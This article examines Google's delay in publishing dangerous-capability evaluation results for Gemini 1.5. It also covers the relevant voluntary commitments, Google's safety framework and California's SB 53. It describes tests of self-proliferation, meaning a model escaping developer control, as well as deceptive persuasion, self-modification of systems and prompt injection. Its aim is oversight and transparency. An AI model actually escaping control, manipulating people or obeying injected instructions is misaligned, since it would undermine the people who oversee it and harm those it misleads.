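# Google's delay in publishing dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5

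## Dangerous-capability tests and the promises to publish them

Gemini 1.5 is a family of AI models that Google announced on 15 February 2024. Google tested the models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and published the results months later in an update to the family's technical report. In late March 2025 Google released a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report, and in April critics pointed to the Gemini 1.5 delay as an earlier example of the same conduct. How strong that comparison is depends first on which results Google had promised to publish, for which models, and by when.

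### What the tests measure and why timing matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could enable large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued early on for running such tests routinely. Shevlane was then at Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, and his co-authors included staff of its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, since a model that is able to write working attack code may still refuse to. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure only the ability, on the cautious assumption that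 somebody will find a way to misuse it or that the model will misbehave unprompted.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the previous generation of models, describes testing them on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model could run programs and inspect files through a Bash command line. The strongest versions solved various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. The models also did badly at spotting security fixes and vulnerabilities in source code. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, experts read the models' answers to 50 hostile questions in each field and judged, for instance, how useful an answer would be to a non-expert.

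Google called these evaluations an early warning system, but it published only a table with a few sentences on each area and no success rates, and promised more detail in a later paper. Readers could learn that the models were weak at hacking but not how weak, so they could not have compared the next model with them.

Outsiders want the results near release because that is when a model's exposure to the world increases sharply. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers share their risk assessments with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public before deployment, so that others could criticise the reasoning while they could still influence the decision. When Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch, it said that without a report, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had run any safety evaluations. Researchers who try to grade companies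 have the same difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on information they had made public, and conceded that a company might keep a promise without leaving any public trace.

There are real arguments for withholding some results, but they mostly support leaving out details or keeping quiet before a launch. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a striking result could draw investment into a new kind of weapon or cyberattack, and that the techniques testers use to bring out a dangerous ability could help someone with bad intentions. They also worried that a competitor who saw strong results before a launch might rush out its own model. For sharing between developers, they suggested that a developer report when a model had passed a high danger threshold and "wait until deployment to share more". It is hard to justify months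 of silence after a public release on these grounds, at least for summary results as general as those Google had already published for Gemini 1.0.

### Technical reports and model cards

Google can publish such results in two kinds of document. A technical report is a long account of a whole model family, which Google revises after first publication. A model card is a shorter document on one model's uses, limits and safety tests. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), so that people choosing between models could compare them on ethical and fairness measures as well as on performance. They intended model cards to be one or two pages long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

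Google's model cards and technical reports overlapped. The company said in *Gemini* that it releases model cards in updates to its technical reports and in documentation for enterprise customers, and it included the card for Gemini Ultra, the largest 1.0 model, as an appendix. Anyone waiting for a new model's card might therefore have had to wait for the next update to a much longer report.

Press accounts tend to use the terms interchangeably. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, treated "system card" and "model card" as other names for a safety report. The label makes no difference when judging Google's promises, since none of them requires a document of either name. The first promise refers to "reports", the second to "transparency reports" and the third to "public transparency".

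### The three promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google. In the sixth commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, in areas such as dangerous capabilities, as far as it can responsibly disclose them. They should also cover the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

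The words "within scope" matter here because a separate clause limits every promise about specific models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass. A company that releases a model slightly behind the leaders therefore doesn't have to publish a report under the sixth commitment, however capable the model is. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, describes this explicit focus on frontier models as a notable feature of the announcement.

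The sixth commitment, which covers public reports, doesn't say when they must be published. The White House's introduction comes closest to setting a deadline. It describes a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and explains that this means testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". Together, these sentences suggest that results should be published before launch, but they state a principle rather than what the companies undertook to do. A critic can fairly cite the introduction to show what the reports were for, but it is weak evidence that Google missed a deadline.

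The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The code's third action calls on developers to report publicly what their systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them. This "should include" transparency reports for "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Developers should include details of the evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, and keep the reports up to date.

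The G7 code is broader than the White House text because it is not limited to models that surpass every existing one, and it refers to "releases" without the word "public". But its terms are looser. It is voluntary guidance, to be followed "in line with a risk-based approach", and it also sets no deadline. The code does not list signatories, but Nolan and Kahn reported that Google was among the companies that committed to comply, and CAIDP includes Google in the first group of companies to publish reports under the G7 process, on 22 April 2025.

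The last promise dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the official press release. The wording is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes matching language from two of the clauses that matter most:

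- Commitment I: companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment.
- Commitment VII: they will "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

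The companies also reaffirmed existing good practices, including public reporting of capabilities and limitations. In Commitment VIII, they promised to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing the risks.

Under the Seoul text, testing has to happen before deployment, but there is no deadline for publishing the results. The only calendar date is for a separate document: each company was to publish a safety framework, a general policy on severe risks, by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A company could meet that deadline and still publish a model's test results late. Google's policy of this kind, the Frontier Safety Framework, also dates from May 2024.

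### Did Gemini 1.5 fall within them?

Whether the White House commitments covered Gemini 1.5 Pro depends on how one reads "current". In *Our next-generation model*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, announced the model and said it performed at a similar level to 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, told reporters that 1.5 Pro was "as capable as" Ultra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024). Ultra had reached subscribers the week before. If the frontier moves as companies release new models, then by Google's own description 1.5 Pro matched an existing product and was not "more powerful" than the frontier.

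If instead the frontier means the models available in July 2023, 1.5 Pro probably exceeds it. Google had said that Ultra set new records on several benchmarks, including 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which Google said it outperformed human experts. A model of Ultra's standard would then beat GPT-4 and the others on the White House's list. The reading in which the frontier moves seems more natural, since "frontier" usually means whatever is newest, and a fixed bar would eventually cover quite ordinary models. But the drafters left both readings open, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, so the ambiguity was bound to matter eventually.

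Gemini 1.5 Pro also had a much larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. It could handle up to 1 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. A million tokens is enough for a codebase of more than 30,000 lines. One large improvement does not obviously make a model more powerful "overall", as the scope clause puts it, but this one could change what a model can do for an attacker. Google's stated practice in *Gemini* was to run dangerous-capability evaluations on versions with "greater or new capabilities", and a thirtyfold increase in context is surely a new capability. The case for testing 1.5 Pro afresh is therefore stronger than the case that the White House text obliged Google to report on it.

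The White House commitment also covers only "public" releases. On 15 February 2024 Google offered 1.5 Pro only in private preview, to a limited group of developers and business customers. Google (2024) invited other developers to sign up for access. On any ordinary reading this was not a public release, so even if 1.5 Pro was within scope, the duty to report would have arisen only when Google opened the model to everyone. Measuring the delay from the February announcement therefore overstates how late Google was by the White House standard.

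The G7 code applies to Gemini 1.5 more clearly than the White House text does. Google introduced the model as its "next generation", so it is hard to describe as anything but a significant new release of an advanced system, and the code does not explicitly exempt previews. Google should therefore have published a transparency report, though the code leaves the timing to the company.

The companies that made the Seoul commitments defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a model equal to Ultra had a good claim to count. But they made the commitments in May 2024, three months after Google announced Gemini 1.5, so Google could not have broken them in February. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, the same month as the announcement, but the UK government's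 press release confirms that it took place in May. At most, the commitments apply to what Google published about Gemini 1.5 from 21 May 2024 onwards, and they contain no rule for models that a company had already announced.

### The letter and the purpose

In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, accused Google of breaching the "spirit" of commitment I of the Seoul text with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had published its first safety report on the model nearly four weeks after the public could use it, and the report did not mention external testing. PauseAI used the word "explicitly" only for commitment VIII, because Google would not say whether governments had taken part in the testing. So even PauseAI, a critic of Google, did not treat late publication as an explicit breach.

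The argument that Google broke the letter of its promises is even weaker for Gemini 1.5, because of the first promise's doubtful scope, the second's open-ended wording and the third's date. The argument that the delay defeated the promises' purpose depends on who had access to the model. While only a limited group of testers had it, outsiders lost little by waiting for results, and Shevlane and colleagues recommended small early deployments as a way to gather evidence about safety. Once anyone could use the model, each further week without results left the public exposed to a risk it could not judge.

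It also matters when Google ran the tests. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that, as of April 2024, Google DeepMind ran "assurance evaluations" on critical safety categories before deciding on public release, using prompts that the development team had never seen. They also wrote that the White House pledge helped guide which risks the company examined first. If the dangerous-capability evaluations of Gemini 1.5 followed that schedule, Google had the results when it opened the model to the public and was late only in publishing them. If the evaluations came afterwards, Google decided to release the model without them, which is a more serious failing than a late report.

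## When the Gemini 1.5 results appeared, and what they said

The Gemini 1.5 results were public by the end of May 2024, and probably a week or two before that, though critics usually date them to June. The exact day is uncertain because Google replaced the technical report on its own website without numbering the versions. The date has to be inferred from what readers wrote about the report at the time.

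### From private preview to general availability

Google published the first technical report alongside the announcement of 15 February. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that before releasing 1.5 Pro, Google had carried out "extensive evaluations across areas including content safety and representational harms", and that it would expand this testing. Google was also developing tests for the model's very long context window. Content safety tests check whether a model produces material such as hate speech. Tests for representational harms look for stereotyping and for worse performance with some social groups. Neither is a dangerous-capability evaluation. The word "including" means Google may have run other tests, but the announcement does not mention hacking or weapons.

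Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained at the time that the safety section of the Gemini 1.5 report amounted to a statement that Google had followed its procedure, with no detail on method. He added that the safety scores were similar to those of Gemini 1.0 Pro and offered little insight.

The start of public access is less clear, but it was probably in April. *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* (Hassabis, 2024), published on 14 May during Google's developer conference, announced that 1.5 Pro was available in public preview, together with a smaller and faster model, 1.5 Flash. *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models* (Velloso and Woodward, 2024) reported that the preview covered more than 200 countries and territories. Neither post gives 14 May as the day 1.5 Pro first opened to everyone. The second mentions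 features that Google had added for developers in April, and the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on models' answers, compared the May model with "its April version". Ordinary consumers got access a little later, since Google was only starting to add 1.5 Pro to its paid Gemini Advanced app on 14 May.

Velloso and Woodward expected general availability in June, but *Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash GA, 1.5 Flash tuning support* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced the stable release of both models on 30 May.

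### Dating the updated report

The results may have appeared as early as 14 May, when Hassabis referred readers to "our updated Gemini 1.5 technical report" for more on both models. The date is uncertain because Google may have replaced the file at that link after he posted.

*Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research*, an article in the Synthedia newsletter, complained that Google habitually added material to papers on its own servers without marking a new version. A copy of the Gemini 1.5 report dated 25 April, in a public archive of research papers, had 77 pages, while the copy on Google's servers in May had 153. Synthedia understood why Google had held back the material on 1.5 Flash until its conference, but noted that much of the new text was about other things. The article compared the sections on mathematics, following instructions and expert questions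 but didn't discuss the safety pages, so there is a small chance that some of the dangerous-capability results were already in the April copy.

The long version was certainly public by 21 or 22 May, when the YouTube channel AI Explained discussed the "refreshed report" in *Microsoft Promises a 'Whale' for GPT-5, Anthropic Delves Inside a Model’s Mind*. The transcript is undated, but the presenter mentions research that Anthropic had released the day before and a resignation from OpenAI a week earlier. He also cites page 125 of the report, so he can't have been using the 77-page version. He doesn't mention the dangerous-capability evaluations, though, so the video doesn't show whether the long version already included their results.

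The earliest datable description of the results is in Mowshowitz's *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024). He wrote that he was about to board a plane to Berkeley for the weekend. In his weekly round-up two issues before *AI #68* (2024), which is dated 14 June, he had told readers that he would fly to a conference there the next day. This puts the review at about 31 May. The review also covers the mathematics section and the study of time saved at work that the AI Explained video had discussed, so Mowshowitz was probably reading the same edition as the one in the video. If so, the results were out by 22 May. He quotes Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind announcing that the company had published the updated report "today", but does not date the quotation.

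The report also came up in response to a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), which he published on the forum LessWrong on 24 May, argued that companies seldom let independent evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities before release. A commenter then pointed him to section 9.6 of the latest Gemini report, on page 71, which describes outside testing of 1.5 Pro. He apologised for missing it and corrected the post, thanking Mary Phuong, lead author on Google DeepMind's main paper about dangerous-capability evaluations. The comment and the correction are undated, so they can't narrow the range of possible publication dates. They do show that the passage was easy to miss, since Stein-Perlman was writing about external testing and still overlooked it in a document that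 had doubled in length without notice.

No account from the time describes a June revision. Nobody can rule one out, because Google did not number its updates, but it could not have been the first publication of results that Mowshowitz had already reviewed. The June date may come from the archive copy, which was weeks behind Google's own in May. If Google uploaded the long version to the archive in June, anyone relying on that copy would have dated the results too late.

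### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on which release you count from and which publication date you accept. The table gives 14 May as the earliest likely date, 31 May as the date by which the results were definitely public, and the whole of June for comparison.

| Release event | Results on 14 May | Results on 31 May | Results in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private preview, 15 February | 89 days | 106 days | 107–136 days |
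| Public preview, probably April | 14–43 days | 31–60 days | 32–90 days |
| General availability, 30 May | 16 days early | 1 day | 2–31 days |

The length of the delay depends much more on which release event it is counted from than on the dispute over May or June. On any of these dates, Google published the results at least three months after the private preview. It published them either before general availability, the event to which it later tied its reports, or one day after.

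The public preview is the fairest starting point for measuring the delay, because developers in general could then build on the model, whether or not Google called it finished. Counted from then, the delay was between two weeks and two months, which is a real gap but much shorter than the one critics describe when they count from February.

### What the tests found

The updated report covers both 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Google describes dangerous-capability evaluations only of 1.5 Pro, and only on text. The evaluations covered self-proliferation, offensive hacking, finding vulnerabilities in code, persuasion, and knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hazards.

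The clearest change was in self-proliferation. Google divides these tasks into milestones, and 1.5 Pro passed 56% of them. Mowshowitz called this a substantial increase. Google had written that the 1.0 models were not close to succeeding on most such tasks. 1.5 Pro still didn't complete any task end to end.

Mowshowitz noticed that on some challenges the model had succeeded at every milestone, and suggested that with enough attempts this could "get interesting". For example, if a task has five milestones and a model has an independent 56% chance of passing each one, it would finish the whole task in about 5.5% of attempts, and would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing at least once in twenty attempts. Real tasks are probably harder, because an average of 56% can include some milestones that the model passes easily and others that it never passes. Still, a score of zero on complete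 tasks is less reassuring when the model passes more than half of the milestones.

For hacking, vulnerability detection and CBRN knowledge, Mowshowitz reports that Google found nothing worrying. He gives no scores.

Results were mixed on the persuasion tests, in which the model tries to charm, mislead or manipulate people in conversation. Mowshowitz thought progress on the "charm offensive" test looked solid, though he considered charm very close to general ability. On three others, "web of lies", "hidden agenda" and "money talks", 1.5 Pro did worse than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and he was curious why a model that was better overall had not improved there. He also noticed Google was testing persuasion although its new Frontier Safety Framework set no threshold for it, and presumed the omission was an oversight.

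The list of areas for 1.5 Pro doesn't include situational awareness, which Google had tested for Gemini 1.0. In that test, Google checked whether a model would notice and use chances to modify the systems it was running on. The list also doesn't include the long context window, 1.5 Pro's most obvious new ability. Google did run a long-context test for ordinary content safety, but Mowshowitz doubted that it was representative. He agreed with Google, however, that longer context had not changed the risks much.

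Overall, he was happy with the testing and thought 1.5 Pro was about as risky as other GPT-4-level models, a little useful for almost any activity but "nothing actively scary". Google had also disclosed that both 1.5 models were highly vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. So there is little reason to think that Google delayed the report to conceal bad news. But people using the preview in April could not have known that the results would be so mild.

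### The outside testers

Google also paid independent groups to test 1.5 Pro. The passage quoted under Stein-Perlman's post describes them as academic, civil society and commercial organisations with expertise in areas such as societal risks, hacking and CBRN. They had access to a February 2024 version of the model "for a number of weeks". They could prompt it through a chat window and a programming interface, but could not examine its inner workings. Each group designed its own methods, with some probing the model by hand and others building automated tests. Some groups worked full time and others one to three days a week.

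The groups could turn 1.5 Pro's safety filters down or off. A filter that blocks a dangerous answer also hides the model's ability to produce it. According to *Gemini*, only the groups testing Gemini 1.0 through the programming interface could weaken its filters, and Google wanted most of the testing done with filters on, to reflect what users would experience. The arrangement for 1.5 Pro was better for finding out what the model could do.

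The testing groups wrote their own reports, and Google DeepMind then rated how severe the findings were, so the public received them filtered through Google's ratings. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the testers found nothing important on CBRN and only marginal gains in hacking, and had various complaints about representational harms.

It is debatable how far this answers Stein-Perlman's criticism. He distinguished external red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for perhaps ten hours each, from external evaluation by specialists who have spent thousands of hours building standard tests. The groups that worked full time for weeks on automated tests seem closer to evaluation, while those that explored the model by hand one or two days a week were doing something more like red-teaming. He acknowledged in his correction that he had left out Google's outside testing, but he did not withdraw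 his general argument.

### Late testing or late publication

The outside groups used a February version of the model, but that doesn't establish whether Google tested late or only published late. Even if Google saved that version on 1 February, the groups had at most two weeks with it before the private preview. They probably kept working after the preview opened, though they may well have finished before public access began. This timing doesn't show when Google's own staff ran the dangerous-capability evaluations. The launch announcement didn't mention such tests, which is weak evidence that they came later.

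Gemini 1.0 is a more useful guide. Google released it in December 2023, ran its published dangerous-capability evaluations in January 2024, and gave the detailed results in a March paper by Phuong and colleagues. The 6 December 2023 version of the technical report, *Gemini*, mentions "ongoing testing for dangerous capabilities", such as biological hazards, persuasion and hacking, but gives no results. The 2 April 2024 version has a section on dangerous capabilities with a table of findings. Google probably wrote that section before the March paper appeared, because it calls the paper "upcoming".

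Google was therefore slow with Gemini 1.0 as well. The detailed results for 1.0 came 86 to 116 days after 6 December, depending on the day in March, and the table came at most 118 days after. These lags are close to the 89 to 106 days between the private preview of 1.5 Pro and its results. But Google had opened 1.0 to outside developers in December, while only a limited group could use 1.5 Pro in its first weeks, so Google was probably quicker with 1.5 Pro when measured from public access.

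Google ran the January tests after releasing 1.0 Pro but before subscribers first got 1.0 Ultra in February. The published tests were therefore late for Pro, while for Ultra only the detailed paper was late. In a footnote to the December report, Google had promised more details "ahead of the general availability" of Ultra. The phrase "ongoing testing" suggests that Google had run some tests before the December release without publishing them.

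By February 2024, Google had a set of tests it had used only weeks before, so the need to invent new ones can't explain a three-month delay. It could have tested 1.5 Pro before the private preview or soon after. But the model kept changing, and Hassabis wrote on 14 May that Google had "significantly improved" it over the previous few months. If Google ran its evaluations on the February version, the results described a weaker model than the one people were using when the results came out. If it waited for the May version, developers had been using 1.5 Pro for up to three months before Google tested the version they would eventually get.

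## Google's rules for when a safety report is due

In April 2025, almost a year after the Gemini 1.5 results came out, Google set out its rule for publishing safety results. Under the rule, the date of the main report depends on how Google labels a release.

### Release labels

Google usually opens a model to outsiders in stages. It starts with a private preview, then gives more outsiders access through an experimental or preview release, before it calls the model final. At general availability, Google declares the model final and supports it for all customers. Google's April 2025 report under the G7 process described gradual release as a safety measure in which staff test a model first, then trusted testers outside the company, then "a small portion of our user base" (Google, 2025).

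Google chooses the labels and can change them later. It called one model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April 2025 and "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" by May. Some models never reach the last stage. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an online index of these documents, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", and the index has no card for it.

### The rule and its changed wording

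Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, begins by stating that Google will publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one to come after the 2.5 series reaches general availability. Google also promises separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

That last promise mattered because the card had no dangerous-capability results, such as measures of the model's skill at hacking or knowledge of weapons. Google listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework among the tests it used, but the card gave safety scores only for automated tests of content safety, tone and instruction-following. Those scores showed that the model's text answers broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than those of a late version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

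Six days later, the G7 questionnaire asked Google how often it updated such documents and how they reflected significant new releases. Google answered that it published model cards and technical reports "regularly", giving the Gemini 1.5 report as an example. On new releases, it pointed to its annual report on responsible AI, and it gave no deadline in either answer.

In the revised edition of 9 May, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google kept the rule of one technical report per model family but removed the sentence promising regular dangerous-capability reports. It wrote instead that it may update model cards "from time-to-time", for example with new evaluations as a model improves. This edition includes the dangerous-capability results, though they may have come out some days earlier. Google marked one paragraph as an update for the model version of 6 May, which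 suggests that the rest of the section was already there.

Google's change from "regular cadences" to "from time-to-time" removed the implication that reports would follow some kind of schedule, so readers no longer had that promise about later models. The change may have been innocent, because Google had promised a report soon, put the results for 2.5 Pro in the model card, and may then have decided that a separate series was unnecessary.

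The rule is also looser than Google's earlier promise to give more details on Gemini Ultra before general availability. In 2025 Google said the technical report would come after general availability, but didn't say how long after.

### Why Google says it need not test every model

Google bases its defence of releasing some models without a new round of tests on its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published on 17 May 2024. The framework is based on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. For example, the 2025 level for CBRN weapons applied to models that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific procedures and so make a mass-casualty attack substantially easier.

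In the May 2025 card, Google argued as follows:

1. For each critical capability level, Google sets an alert threshold, a warning point "significantly below" the level itself.
2. It tests its frontier models at regular intervals and compares the results with the thresholds.
3. If a model stays under a threshold, its successors would have to improve by more than the whole gap between threshold and level to become dangerous.
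4. Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will improve that much.
5. It can therefore release those models without repeating the tests, unless it sees an exceptional jump in ability.

The argument can be written as an inequality. Suppose ability could be measured on one scale, with the critical level at C and the alert threshold at A. If ability rises by at most r points a month and test rounds are T months apart, the inference is safe as long as rT is no larger than C − A. As an invented example, suppose the critical level is 100, the alert threshold is 70 and the rounds are four months apart. At 5 points a month, the successors of a model just under the threshold would score at most 90 before the next round. At 8 points a month, they could reach almost 102, and Google could release a model above the critical level without having tested it.

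Google calls the premise in step 4 an "approximate continuity assumption", which its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses more fully. In effect, the premise is that dangerous abilities grow gradually. It would be false if a new training method produced a sudden leap. The exception for exceptional jumps helps only if Google notices the jump before release, and general benchmarks may not reveal it. A model could get much better at one kind of laboratory work while its overall scores barely changed. Faster progress would also make the inference unreliable unless Google tested more often, which the framework allows for.

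Google's tests can also miss a model that is above the threshold if outsiders can get better performance from it than Google's testers did. Google tries to prevent this by testing models with scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

The argument held up for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level, and when it tested 2.5 Pro, the model reached none. But 2.5 Pro did pass the alert threshold for one of the hacking levels, so Google could no longer assume, as it had after testing 2.0, that the next version would be safe in that area. For the 6 May version, Google repeated some of the hacking tests and relied on the earlier results for most other risks.

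All of this concerns when to test a model, so it is a poor excuse for not publishing the results. If Google relies on an older model's results to release a new one, outsiders need those results to check its reasoning. Google could have published the Gemini 2.0 scores on the day it released 2.5 Pro, with a page explaining why they were low enough, but it never published a model card for 2.0 Pro.

Google has since narrowed its use of the argument. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company runs these tests for the first external deployment of every new frontier model. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, requires a full assessment before that first deployment. Google may skip it for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. Later versions of a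 model need a new assessment only if they are more capable in a way that could undermine Google's case that the risk is acceptable. Versions generally count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

However, Google described its alert thresholds in May 2025 as "significantly below" the critical levels, while the glossary of version 3.1 describes them as only "marginally earlier". If the gap is smaller, a model can improve less between tests before it reaches a critical level. Google doesn't publish the size of the gap, so only the description may have changed.

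Version 3.1 doesn't promise a public report on each model. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities. It may also consider telling other organisations.

### Was Gemini 1.5 late by this rule?

Google stated the rule in 2025, so it could not have broken it in 2024, but the rule shows what Google considers acceptable. Under the rule, the detailed report comes after general availability. The Gemini 1.5 results were public by the day after general availability at the latest, so they were not late by that standard. But the rule sets no limit on how long after general availability the report may come, so results published in December would not have been late either, and Google deserves little credit for meeting it.

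The obvious objection is that people use preview models. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that when Google published the first 2.5 Pro card, outsiders could already reach the model through two Google products, with some limits, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. Whether Google considers the model finished makes no difference to someone who wants help with a cyberattack. This is also a reason to count the reporting lag for Gemini 1.5 from its public preview.

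Google could reply that preview models keep changing, so a long report on each would soon be out of date. That is a fair reason to delay the long report, but not a short, dated summary of the dangerous-capability results, which is roughly what the revised 2.5 Pro card became.

A Google spokesperson had said that the fuller safety report would come "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, wrote on X that this might mean no separate results for fine-tuned versions, which a developer trains further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. Kahn and Nolan reported his warning that such versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

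A single report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed an important result from another model in the family, 2.5 Deep Think, though Google didn't describe that variant as fine-tuned. 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold only for hacking. Google later disclosed that Deep Think was the first to pass the CBRN alert threshold, and that the company initially couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Further analysis found that it had not. Google did publish a separate card for Deep Think, which Google DeepMind dates to 1 August 2025, and cards for several other 2.5 models. Bankston's fear that variants would go undocumented has therefore not fully come true, but Google's stated rule didn't require those cards.

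### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's practice improved with Gemini 3. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the company published a report on the model's critical capability levels "to accompany the launch". The capability report is dated only November 2025, so Google's statement is the only evidence that it came out with the model. The model card is dated 18 November.

Google ran its full set of early-warning tests on Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached no critical level, though it again passed the alert threshold for hacking. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older test set and none of 13 in a newer one. Google ran its full CBRN evaluations on a similar, earlier version, then checked that the final version was not materially more capable and ran a few more CBRN tests as a precaution. Developers that want to publish on release day will often have to test an earlier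 version like this, which is reasonable if they report the difference, as Google did.

There is less evidence for the models in between. The index lists cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated 19 February 2026, and for a series of smaller Flash models, dated up to September. These dates are for the latest updates, so they don't show whether each card was ready on release day.

The record for Gemini 4 Argon is clearer. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that the model was "rolling out soon". It opened to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to a second post with the same title (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The index dates the card's latest update to 13 October, so a card existed on release day. On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

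The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, without a day, so it came out at most 18 days after the model's public release, and possibly on the same day. It covers CBRN, hacking, manipulation, loss of control and testing by independent groups in more than 90 pages.

### What California requires

Publishing on time is no longer entirely Google's choice. California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and Google's revenue is far higher.

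California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an older one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

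The reporting duty under this California law doesn't depend on what a release is called. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A public preview therefore triggers the duty. A private preview may trigger it, depending on whether Google mainly wants feedback or is letting customers build products.

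| Release | Technical report under Google's 2025 rule | Tests under Google's 2026 framework | Public report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small private preview | Not yet due | Google may skip them if it accepts the risk | Due unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| First public preview | Not yet due | Due before release | Due by release |
| General availability | Due afterwards, with no deadline | Due again only after a material gain in ability | Due again only for a substantially modified version |
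| Later fine-tuned version | No separate report | Due only after a material gain in ability | Due only if substantially modified |

The law only partly addresses Bankston's worry about fine-tuned versions. Each large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so Google makes the first judgement. The risk summaries also cover assessments the developer carried out under that framework, so Google largely chooses the tests. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

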